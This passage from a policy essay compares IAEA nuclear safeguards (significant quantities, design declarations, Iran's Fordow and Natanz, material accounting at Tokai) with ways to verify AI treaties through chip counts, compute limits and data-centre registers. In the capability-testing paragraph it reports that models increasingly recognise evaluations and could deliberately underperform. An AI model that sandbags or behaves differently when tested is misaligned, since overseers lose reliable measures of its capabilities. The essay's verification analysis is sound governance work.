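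The critics had the stronger technical argument, though a lower number would not by itself have given inspectors better instruments. The politics are more instructive for anyone designing an AI threshold, because the governments that used their power to keep the old number were the ones whose industries would have paid for a stricter one.

### What an AI inspectorate could count

Kilograms work as a unit for plutonium because inspectors can use one measurement to determine both how much there is and roughly how many bombs it could make, but AI development has no equally convenient measure.

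Chips are the easiest thing to count. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would have to convert the count into processing speed, since a new chip can do the work of several old ones. But the total shows only what a developer could do, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. A cheating state could also spread one training run over many sites that each seem too small to inspect.

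The IAEA has considered a similar trick, in which a state takes less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. It judged this unattractive to the state because so many operators and staff would have to cooperate, and it thought the inspections needed to prevent it would be politically unacceptable. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a small team can control machines at many sites over a network.

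Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model, is a closer measure of the danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it as a trigger because it is objective and lets regulators act before a dangerous model exists. Inspectors would have to estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use, then compare the result with the developer's records.

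Inspections would also have to be frequent. Regulatory proposals often mention clusters that perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of full speed. A yearly inspection could therefore miss an entire training run.

Compute limits that cover only pretraining miss what developers do afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for good answers. Counting all training compute would only partly solve this problem. GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI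 attributes to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the later phases of training with a smaller model.

An inspector could also register model weights by recording each declared file's size and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This would help show that the model a company runs is the one it submitted for testing. It would not reveal undeclared copies, and there is nothing to register until training is over. A limit on weights also could not work like the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, because a single file is enough to do harm and a larger file is not always more dangerous.

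Capability tests measure the danger most directly. An inspector could record, for instance, how many of a set of hacking tasks a model completes. But nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of, so Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. A November 2026 entry in *Notes*, a collection of informal research by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake. This is mainly a problem for alignment tests, but a model that knows it is being tested for capability could also underperform on purpose.

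In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to set common limits. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because loss measures a result, a developer with a more efficient method would reach the limit with less compute, and nobody would have to correct the rule. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that loss is "directionally much better than just compute".

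Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. An inspectorate would also need to test every model on the same text, which would have to be one that no developer had trained on. OpenAI used its own code, which it is unlikely to want to give to competitors.

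The most workable choice for now is probably to count chips and use the count to check compliance with a rule on total training compute. The counterpart of the IAEA's significant quantity would then be enough unexplained compute to train a forbidden model.

### Why a compute limit has to fall

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and on designs that matured decades ago, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP has to fall to a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years to restrict the same capabilities. If governments left it at 10^26, a developer could by then lawfully train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the governments signed the agreement.

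Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of about threefold to fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a wider range, from twofold to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a compilation published in October 2026, relies for pre-training on a 2024 study of 231 language models. That study found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. Its 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would put the corrected limit after two years between 2.5 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

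The models in that study date from 2012 to 2023, and progress may have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this is not a rate of algorithmic progress. A forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

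Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a small developer, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the field would need about three and a half years to achieve such a saving. The result compares two developers, not two dates, so it gives no yearly rate either. It does show that an average can badly understate the efficiency of the most efficient developer, the one a limit has to restrain.

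A correction factor for algorithmic progress that is right for the largest developers could be far too strict for small ones. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retested key innovations in small training runs, added estimates for others from the literature, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Their further experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from methods that help more in larger runs.

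The price of using AI is the wrong basis for correcting the 10^26 limit. The cost of getting answers of a given quality from a finished model can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies run their models more efficiently, so it may fall much faster than the compute needed for training. If it fell 13-fold a year, correcting the limit at that rate would lower it to 5.9 × 10^23 after two years, about nineteen times lower than the threefold estimate implies.

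### How a revisable limit might work

A threshold for AI cannot stay fixed the way the IAEA's 8 kilograms for plutonium has, because AI progress would soon make it too high. If the IAEA's figure was eight times too high in 1994, it is still roughly eight times too high. But if AI progress is threefold a year, a threshold that was exactly right when governments signed it would be nine times too high two years later.

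Governments could give somebody the power to revise the compute limit. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly and could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than any earlier model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a method that such a panel could adopt. It groups models into narrow bands of capability, finds the first model in each band whose training compute is known, then identifies later ones that needed less than any before them. An inspectorate would have better data for this than outside researchers do, because licensed developers would have to declare their compute.

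The panel would always be late because it could react only to models someone had already trained. A safety margin would compensate for some of the delay. With yearly reviews and threefold progress each year, the limit would have to start at a third of the level the panel considered dangerous. At the fastest rate in the 2024 study's interval, it would have to start at less than a sixth of that level.

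Getting governments to accept a lower number would be harder than calculating it. The IAEA's quantities have stayed the same for almost fifty years, even though they are planning guidelines and not treaty terms. Some changes also need each state's consent. If the Board adds a substance to the nuclear materials that comprehensive agreements cover, the addition applies only to states that accept it. An AI agreement with similar rules would probably keep its first threshold for much too long. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the agreement and let the panel adjust the rate when the evidence changed. Governments that preferred the old limit would then have to win a vote to keep it, not just block a change.

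A falling limit would gradually require smaller companies, and perhaps university laboratories, to get licences. It would not affect models that developers had lawfully trained under an earlier limit. It would also make inspection more demanding every year. Suppose a developer's data centres can perform 10^27 FLOP a year. With a limit of 10^26, inspectors must account for just over 90 per cent of that capacity to rule out a forbidden training run. When the limit has fallen to 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, they must account for about 99 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the developer's capacity had grown at that rate over those two years, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.04 per cent of it.

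## Declaring facilities and checking their design

Inspectors need to know where the machines are and how many each building can hold before they can account for a developer's computing capacity. The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear plants, so it requires each state to describe every plant in advance, then sends inspectors to compare the description with the building.

### From the questionnaire to the measurement points

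The description begins with a form called the design information questionnaire. The operator gives the plant's purpose, capacity and location, and draws a layout showing where nuclear material will move and which machines will process it. The operator also explains how staff will measure the material and take inventory of it. Inspectors later use the form as a checklist, according to the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for reactors.

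A state can declare a planned facility before it can answer the whole questionnaire. The IAEA's guidance for states gives "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each" as an example of a sufficient first notice. The state then provides the location, drawings and process layouts as engineers settle them. The completed questionnaire is due at least 180 days before construction starts.

The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, the zones for which it will compare what enters, leaves and remains. In each area it chooses key measurement points, where inspectors can measure material as it moves or in storage. The IAEA's model agreement ties the size of an area to how accurately the operator can measure the material in it. An error of 1 per cent on 100 kilograms of plutonium is 1 kilogram, but on two tonnes it is 20 kilograms, or two and a half significant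 quantities. Smaller areas reduce the error but need more measurements. Cameras and seals can reduce that work. If they show that material can leave a room by only one route, a single instrument on that route may be enough. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves trade secrets.

Inspectors visit during construction, when they can still see pipes that concrete will later cover. They look for diversion paths built into the plant, such as an extra pipe through which an operator could draw off plutonium before it reached the instruments. Iran tried to stop such visits to its unfinished reactor at Arak, arguing that the project was too early in its development to justify them. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) rejected this argument because design verification continues throughout a plant's life, whether or not nuclear material has arrived, and found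 Iran's refusal inconsistent with its safeguards agreement.

A state must also notify the IAEA before it changes a plant in a way that affects safeguards. In early 2023 the IAEA reported that Iran had not done so at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant near Qom. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post described the change as a new connection between two centrifuge cascades that were enriching uranium to up to 60 per cent. The International Crisis Group quotes the agency's complaint that it had lost the chance to adjust its inspections beforehand. The IAEA then inspected the plant more often and more intensively. The head of Iran's nuclear organisation called the IAEA's report incorrect.

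### Planning for inspectors before the plant exists

Safeguards equipment needs wall brackets, cable conduits and places to attach seals. Whitlock (2024) explains in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* that these cost little if engineers include them in the early drawings and much more once the design is final. Safeguards by design means discussing such needs while the plant is still being planned.

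Some plants would be very hard to inspect without equipment developed for them. Operators of CANDU reactors, a Canadian type, change the fuel while the reactor is running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. So from the late 1970s, engineers developed detectors that register fuel leaving the core and counters that record each bundle. At Rokkasho in Japan, the first commercial-scale reprocessing plant in a country with a comprehensive agreement, the agency and the operator developed automatic monitoring and sampling alongside the plant itself, starting in the late 1980s. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes similar preparations for floating reactors, molten salt reactors and underground repositories for spent fuel.

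All this is voluntary for designers. States must submit early design information, but the companies that design and sell nuclear plants have no such legal duty, as Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues point out in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design*. A designer can ignore inspectors' needs without breaking any rule, and the operator and the agency have to deal with the resulting problems later.

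### The deadline for declaring a new plant

Until 1992, the IAEA's standard text required states to submit a new plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. A state could build almost an entire enrichment plant in secret and still meet the deadline. In 1992, the year after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the Board asked states to give notice as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorise its construction, whichever comes first. This rule is called modified Code 3.1, after its place in the subsidiary arrangements, the technical document that each state negotiates alongside its safeguards agreement.

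Iran was still using the old text in August 2002, when media reports described a large underground nuclear site at Natanz. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about the reports in September and arranged a visit for October, but it did not take place until February 2003. During that visit, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes a nearly finished pilot plant, with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings installed, and a commercial plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, which was still under construction. The work was further along than the agency had realised, according to the Arms Control Association.

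Much of this secrecy was probably legal. The commercial plant was not due to receive its first centrifuges until early 2005, so under the old text Iran could have kept quiet about it until at least the middle of 2004. Iran planned to start the pilot plant in June 2003, and if uranium was to go in that month, the old deadline for declaring it had passed around December 2002. The failures the agency listed in June 2003 concerned uranium imported in 1991 and the places where Iran had stored and processed it, not the hidden construction at Natanz.

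The reporting deadline therefore determines whether a secret construction site is a violation. By the IAEA's definition, a plant under construction counts as undeclared only if the state was already obliged to report it. A secret site might have been lawful under the old text, but under modified Code 3.1 the secrecy is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the building was for.

Iran accepted the modified rule within days of ElBaradei's visit, but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. On 21 September 2009 it told the agency that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow. Four days later the leaders of France, Britain and the United States revealed the plant publicly, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* recounts.

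Inspectors spent two days at Fordow in October. They examined every area, photographed the pipework and took environmental samples. The plant was at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades, though Iran had not yet installed any. The visit confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted.

The IAEA could not establish when Iran had decided to build the plant, or why. Iran said its nuclear organisation had received the site in the second half of 2007, to keep enrichment going if Natanz were bombed, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The agency asked for the original engineering drawings and a meeting with the project manager to settle the matter. Had Iran followed the modified rule, the agency would have received design information as the project developed.

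The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) states that when a country declares a plant late, inspectors have less time to plan and less reason to believe that no other plants are under construction. The second problem is harder to remedy. Iran assured the agency that it had no more undeclared plants, but the agency had only Iran's word for this, and Iran had just declared Fordow about two years late, even by its own account of when construction began.

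The agency held that Iran could not drop the modified rule without its consent, but its legal adviser found it difficult to call a return to the old rule a breach of the safeguards agreement. The agency had accepted the old rule for some 22 years, and more than 60 states with small quantities protocols were not bound by the modified one. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply modified Code 3.1 (UN Security Council, 2011). The IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran was still refusing to do so. When inspections stopped the following month, inspectors had not seen a newly announced enrichment plant at Isfahan.

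Iran's stated reason for hiding Fordow, that it might be attacked, still deserves an answer. Israel and the United States attacked Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, long after Iran had declared both. Governments could reasonably fear that a register of AI data centres would also serve as a list of targets. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so an attacker would learn little from their addresses and much more from plans of their power supplies.

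### A register of data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for the use of known data centres from ruling out hidden ones. A register would mainly help with the first. Most entries in the nuclear questionnaire have a plausible counterpart for AI.

| Nuclear design information | Entry in a data-centre register | What inspectors could check it against |
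|---|---|---|
| Owner, operator and purpose | Owner, operator and largest users | Contracts and licences |
| Capacity | Maximum power and cooling, in megawatts | Grid connection, transformers and chillers |
| Layout and main equipment | Floor plans and rack positions | Visits during construction |
| Flow of nuclear material | Network links within and out of the building | Cable routes and switches |
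| Key measurement points | Power meters and network entry points | The inspectorate's own instruments |

The developer or the company that runs the data centre would file Krawec's confidential hardware inventory as a separate document. The register would show how many chips the building could hold, so inspectors could ask why a site with power for 10,000 chips had declared only 6,000.

Power is also a sensible basis for deciding which sites must register, since owners cannot quickly increase it and the electricity company has its own records. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A 15-megawatt building could run 10,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the building would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.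 If the limit on training compute later fell to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same building could reach it in 32 days, so the power threshold for compulsory registration would have to fall too.

Power readings could also expose a hidden room, but only at a fairly small site. On the same assumptions, 1,000 undeclared chips draw 1.5 megawatts, which is a tenth of the load at a 15-megawatt site but only 0.5 per cent at a 300-megawatt site. Normal fluctuations at the larger site could conceal that draw. Inspectors there would do better to walk through the building before the walls are closed, count the power feeds and cooling pipes, and compare them with the drawings.

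A hidden cable might be more dangerous than a hidden room. It could connect a declared group of chips to a training run elsewhere, or carry model weights out of the building, much as an extra pipe could carry plutonium past the instruments. But a data-centre operator can change what its chips do through software alone, whereas Iran had to alter the connections between its cascades to change what they could do. Inspectors would therefore learn very little about what a site was doing by checking its design or counting its chips.

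Designing data centres for inspection would help with that. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. Owners could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest interception devices require redesigned hardware close to the chip, so developers would have to plan for them before ordering hardware. Many of these devices do not exist yet, but leaving space and cable routes for them would be cheap. A licence could require this, although the corresponding nuclear practice is voluntary.

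The deadline for registration would have to be early, because data centres can be built much faster than enrichment plants. In 2024 the AI company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, by its own account. A rule like the IAEA's old one, which set the deadline 180 days before nuclear material arrived, would have required xAI to register before the work began, but inspectors would still have had only a few months to prepare. The duty to register could start with the decision to build or convert a site, or with the application for a grid connection if that came first. Iran's case suggests putting this duty in the treaty itself and leaving only details such as the size threshold to an annex that governments can revise more easily.

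### Rented chips, linked sites and new hardware

A developer might rent chips instead of owning a data centre. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has a form for small sites, the *Qualifying Nuclear Facilities with Limited Operation Design Information Questionnaire*, with separate lines for the owner and the operator. An AI register would need a third line for the developer renting the chips. Registering every cloud customer would be impractical because there are too many and they change too often. Cloud providers could instead report any customer that reserved more than a set number of chips, after checking whether several customers were really one company. One advantage over the nuclear arrangement is that inspectors could use the cloud provider's records, which the developer did not write.

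Training one model at several sites is harder to deal with. The IAEA may combine material balance areas at different sites into one for its accounts, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with data centres joined by high-capacity cables. It would add up their computing power and apply the registration threshold to the total. But some training methods exchange data between sites only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections are enough. The building plans would then not show that the sites were working together, and inspectors would have to rely on records of what the chips had run.

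Replacing a data centre's chips can change its computing capacity more than rebuilding it would. If new chips performed three times as many operations for the same power, the 15-megawatt building would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days instead of 290, with the same structure and grid connection. Modified Code 3.1 also covers decisions to modify an existing plant, and a similar rule for AI could require owners to give notice when they order replacement chips. Owners replace chips every few years, and each replacement would be a chance to install monitoring that the old hardware could not support.

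When a facility's owner and user are in different countries, both governments might report the same training run, but the country where the facility is located would have to register it, because only that country's government can let inspectors in during construction. If that country had not joined the agreement, inspectors would have no right to visit. Member governments could still forbid licensed developers to rent there, but they could enforce the ban only if they found out about violations.

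## Keeping accounts of material and of chips

From a plant's declared design, inspectors learn how much material it could hold. To find out whether any has gone missing they need accounts, which work much like a warehouse's. The operator of each material balance area starts from the amount measured at the last stocktaking, adds what has arrived since and subtracts what has left. The total is what should be present. Staff then measure what is there, and the difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

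MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,990. It should then contain 510 kilograms. If staff find 498, the MUF is 12 kilograms, or one and a half significant quantities. If they find 515, the MUF is minus 5 kilograms, an apparent gain.

### Why bulk plants rarely balance

The IAEA expects a MUF of zero wherever material stays in countable items, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor, and investigates any other figure as a problem. A reprocessing plant dissolves its fuel in acid, so a MUF of exactly zero there would be a coincidence. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes several causes of MUF in plants that handle material in bulk. Powder clings to machinery and collects in cracks, and staff can recover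 it only by taking the equipment apart. Contaminated scrap gives unreliable readings, and operators have to estimate some quantities they cannot measure.

Every measurement is also slightly wrong. Repeating it averages out the random part of the error, but not the systematic part, which is the same each time. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, give an example from Rokkasho, the large Japanese reprocessing plant. The plant first measures dissolved fuel accurately in a special tank, where thin tubes gauge the liquid's pressure. The designers had put sheaths around the tubes to steady them, but tests before start-up showed that air bubbles collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

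For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard error of 1 per cent when an operator closes a material balance. It set this figure in the 1970s and still listed it in 2022. *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson, 2009) applies it to the Rokkasho plant. Rokkasho is meant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, so a 1 per cent error on a year's throughput is about 80 kilograms.

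Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should set off an alarm. Even if nobody has taken anything, the yearly MUF will scatter around zero with a standard error of 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. A real loss of 132 kilograms would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, which brings it to 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kilograms (33 significant quantities). In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar estimate of 246 kilograms for Rokkasho, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms.

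Smaller losses would probably not set off an alarm. If a state took 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, the chance of an alarm would be about 25 per cent. If it took 8 kilograms, the chance would be about 6 per cent, barely higher than if it had taken nothing.

Better instruments would help only a little. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the plant far from the goal of detecting one significant quantity. At 0.7 per cent, the detectable loss is still 184 kilograms. All these numbers assume that the plant runs at full capacity, but it never has, and it was still under construction at the end of 2025.

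### Balancing the books more often

If operators close the balance more often, less plutonium passes through in each period, so the error is smaller. The table spreads Rokkasho's 8,000 kilograms evenly over the year. It leaves out the error in measuring material still in the plant at the end of each period, so real errors would be larger.

| Balance period | Plutonium handled | Standard error | Loss detectable with 95 per cent probability |
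|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

In theory, weekly balances would reveal the sudden loss of enough material for a bomb, and Miller reached the same conclusion. But a full stocktaking of a large plant takes a week or more. Weekly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms in an average year. And a state could take about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error, and have enough for a bomb within a year. Analysts can add up the weekly results to look for such slow theft, but any systematic errors add up too.

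Operators can avoid stopping the plant by using near-real-time accountancy. They keep running records of the material in each tank and container, share them with the IAEA, and estimate what they cannot measure. The method was studied from 1978 at Tokai, a much smaller Japanese reprocessing plant, and introduced there in 1991 with monthly balances. Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, and that some of the solution was always in pipes and pumps where nobody could measure it. Because the process kept flowing, staff had to agree on a moment at which to record it, and they tried to have as much liquid as possible in calibrated tanks at that moment.

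Instruments in those tanks also recorded the solution as it moved. Such monitoring barely reduces the error in the balance, but it makes theft harder to disguise, because a diversion would have to look like a normal transfer in the records of several tanks at once. Johnson also recommended random inspections at short notice, to catch what the accounts would not show.

An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, showed how slowly even an advanced system could react. In 2001 its operator and Euratom, which inspected it, described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". A pipe later began to leak dissolved fuel inside the plant, and about 190 kilograms of plutonium escaped from the process before anyone found the leak in 2005. The plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice something wrong, ahead of the safety alarms, when their measurements of arriving fuel stopped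 matching the expected amounts. By then the leak was eight months old. The accounts had worked, but many times more slowly than the one-month goal for separated plutonium.

### Two shortages at Tokai

Tokai also had a plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator noticed that unusual amounts of powder were sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built a system to measure the powder without opening the boxes, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the measurements were too imprecise to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, the loss of 8 kilograms.

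The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the shortage public in May 1994. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," the operator's spokesman said, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million removing and cleaning the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

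The reprocessing plant had a larger shortage. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have, nearly 3 per cent of the total. This was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what the sender of a batch declares and what the recipient measures. The power stations had only calculated the plutonium content of the spent fuel they sent, since nobody can weigh the plutonium in a fuel rod, and the plant measured it after dissolving the fuel.

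By April the government had explained most of the gap. It attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the ministry blamed the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes, and that the IAEA endorsed the new figures. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, ElBaradei said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the three corrections so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure, which is a fair objection to the figures but not evidence of theft.

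Nobody has shown that plutonium left either plant, and both shortages have a plausible ordinary explanation. But Japan, which was cooperating and had some of the best equipment available, still needed years to settle shortages that inspectors were supposed to resolve within a month. A hostile government could have offered the same explanations. An AI inspectorate should agree in advance how long an operator may leave a shortage unexplained, and who pays for the shutdown when only a full stocktaking can settle it.

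### Counting items instead

Accounts take much less work to check when the material comes as separate items than when it is in bulk. At the end of 2025, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the country had 173 tonnes of plutonium at its power reactors, nearly all of it in fuel assemblies, and 31 tonnes at reprocessing facilities. National inspectors spent 183 person-days that year at 58 power reactors and 717 at three reprocessing facilities, although neither Rokkasho nor Tokai was operating. The difference between items and bulk explains only part of this gap, because separated plutonium also deserves closer attention.

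Inspectors do not have to check every item. The IAEA calculates how many to pick at random with this formula:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the smallest number a cheat would have to remove to obtain the target amount, and β is the acceptable probability of missing the theft. Suppose an AI developer declares 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing if 1,000 are missing. Then β is 0.1 and d is 1,000, so β^(1/d) is about 0.9977, and inspectors need to check 100,000 × (1 − 0.9977), or about 230, chips. Each random check has a 1 per cent chance of landing on a missing chip, so all 230 checks will miss about one time in ten.

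Noticing a smaller loss takes a larger sample. To notice 100 missing chips, inspectors would need to check 2,277, and to notice 10 they would need to check 20,568, a fifth of the total. Ten chips cannot train a frontier model, so inspectors would have little reason to check that many. But a developer might take ten chips from each of 100 such sites. Inspectors could counter this by treating all the sites as one population. They would then need 23,000 checks in total, or about 230 per site, for the same 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing.

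The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip when they come to it. The IAEA distinguishes between items missing all or most of their material, items missing part of it, and items missing only a little. A data centre could have empty casings, server boards with half their chips removed, or old chips with new labels. Reading serial numbers would not expose all of these. A better check would be to make each selected chip run a short test, or use a secret key built in at the factory to answer a challenge. Baker and colleagues warn that security features on chips have unsolved technical problems, and that owners may have to replace chips without these features.

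A developer could also move chips from one site to another between visits so that inspectors counted them twice. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing and prevent it partly by inspecting several plants at the same time. If 3 per cent of 100,000 chips failed every year, 3,000 would be written off as scrap, though some might still work. Inspectors would have to watch the scrapped chips being destroyed. Otherwise a developer could attribute missing chips to scrap, as missing plutonium at Tokai was attributed to waste.

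With these precautions, a chip inventory could be far more exact than a plutonium balance. But inspectors can only estimate how much computing the chips have done, so in this respect computing is like a bulk material. If a developer's chips could perform 10^27 FLOP a year and the estimate had a standard error of 1 per cent, inspectors could reliably detect only a gap of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP or more. That would be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not if the limit were lowered to 1.1 × 10^25. With an error of 5 per cent, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors could miss an entire training run that exceeded even the higher limit.

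### Checking the first declaration

Every balance starts with an opening inventory, but inspectors cannot check the first one against an earlier count. They also cannot show by sampling that it is complete, because they can sample only the items it lists.

South Africa is the best-known case in which the IAEA had to check such a list. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and submitted its first inventory that October. It had been enriching uranium outside full international inspection since the 1970s, and many governments suspected it of having made bombs. IAEA inspectors collected the pilot enrichment plant's old operating records and used them to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. When they compared this estimate with the declared stock and the uranium-235 left in the waste, the figures did not quite match at first.

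In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Inspectors then visited the former weapons sites and traced the bomb material back into the declared stock. The agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. It relied on old records that contained errors, so it could not rule out a small hidden reserve.

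The South African government had good reasons to help inspectors. It wanted to end the country's isolation, and it could admit to having built nuclear weapons without admitting to a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had built them before it joined. It let inspectors visit places that its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to open.

A chip register would have to begin with a much larger reconstruction, because manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register that follows chips from the factory and includes checks on buyers and on the chips' locations after sale. That should work well for new chips, since so few companies make them. For chips already sold, inspectors could use the manufacturers' sales records as they used South Africa's operating records. But the first buyer is often a distributor or a server maker,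 and each resale makes the chips harder to trace. A government with its own chip industry could also falsify the production records. If 10 million chips were in use and inspectors could not trace 1 per cent of them, 100,000 would be missing from the register. On the assumptions used earlier for a 15-megawatt data centre, 10,000 of those could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find, because their owners have the most to lose by declaring them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know so little. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the $160 million smuggling case mentioned earlier would account for only about 5,000 chips.

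Governments could offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled chips before a deadline, so that, as in South Africa, an honest first declaration would not be self-incriminating. The United States might object that this would reward people for breaking its export laws. Without some such offer, though, an unknown number of chips would be missing from the register at the start and from every later balance.

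### What accounts cannot do for model weights

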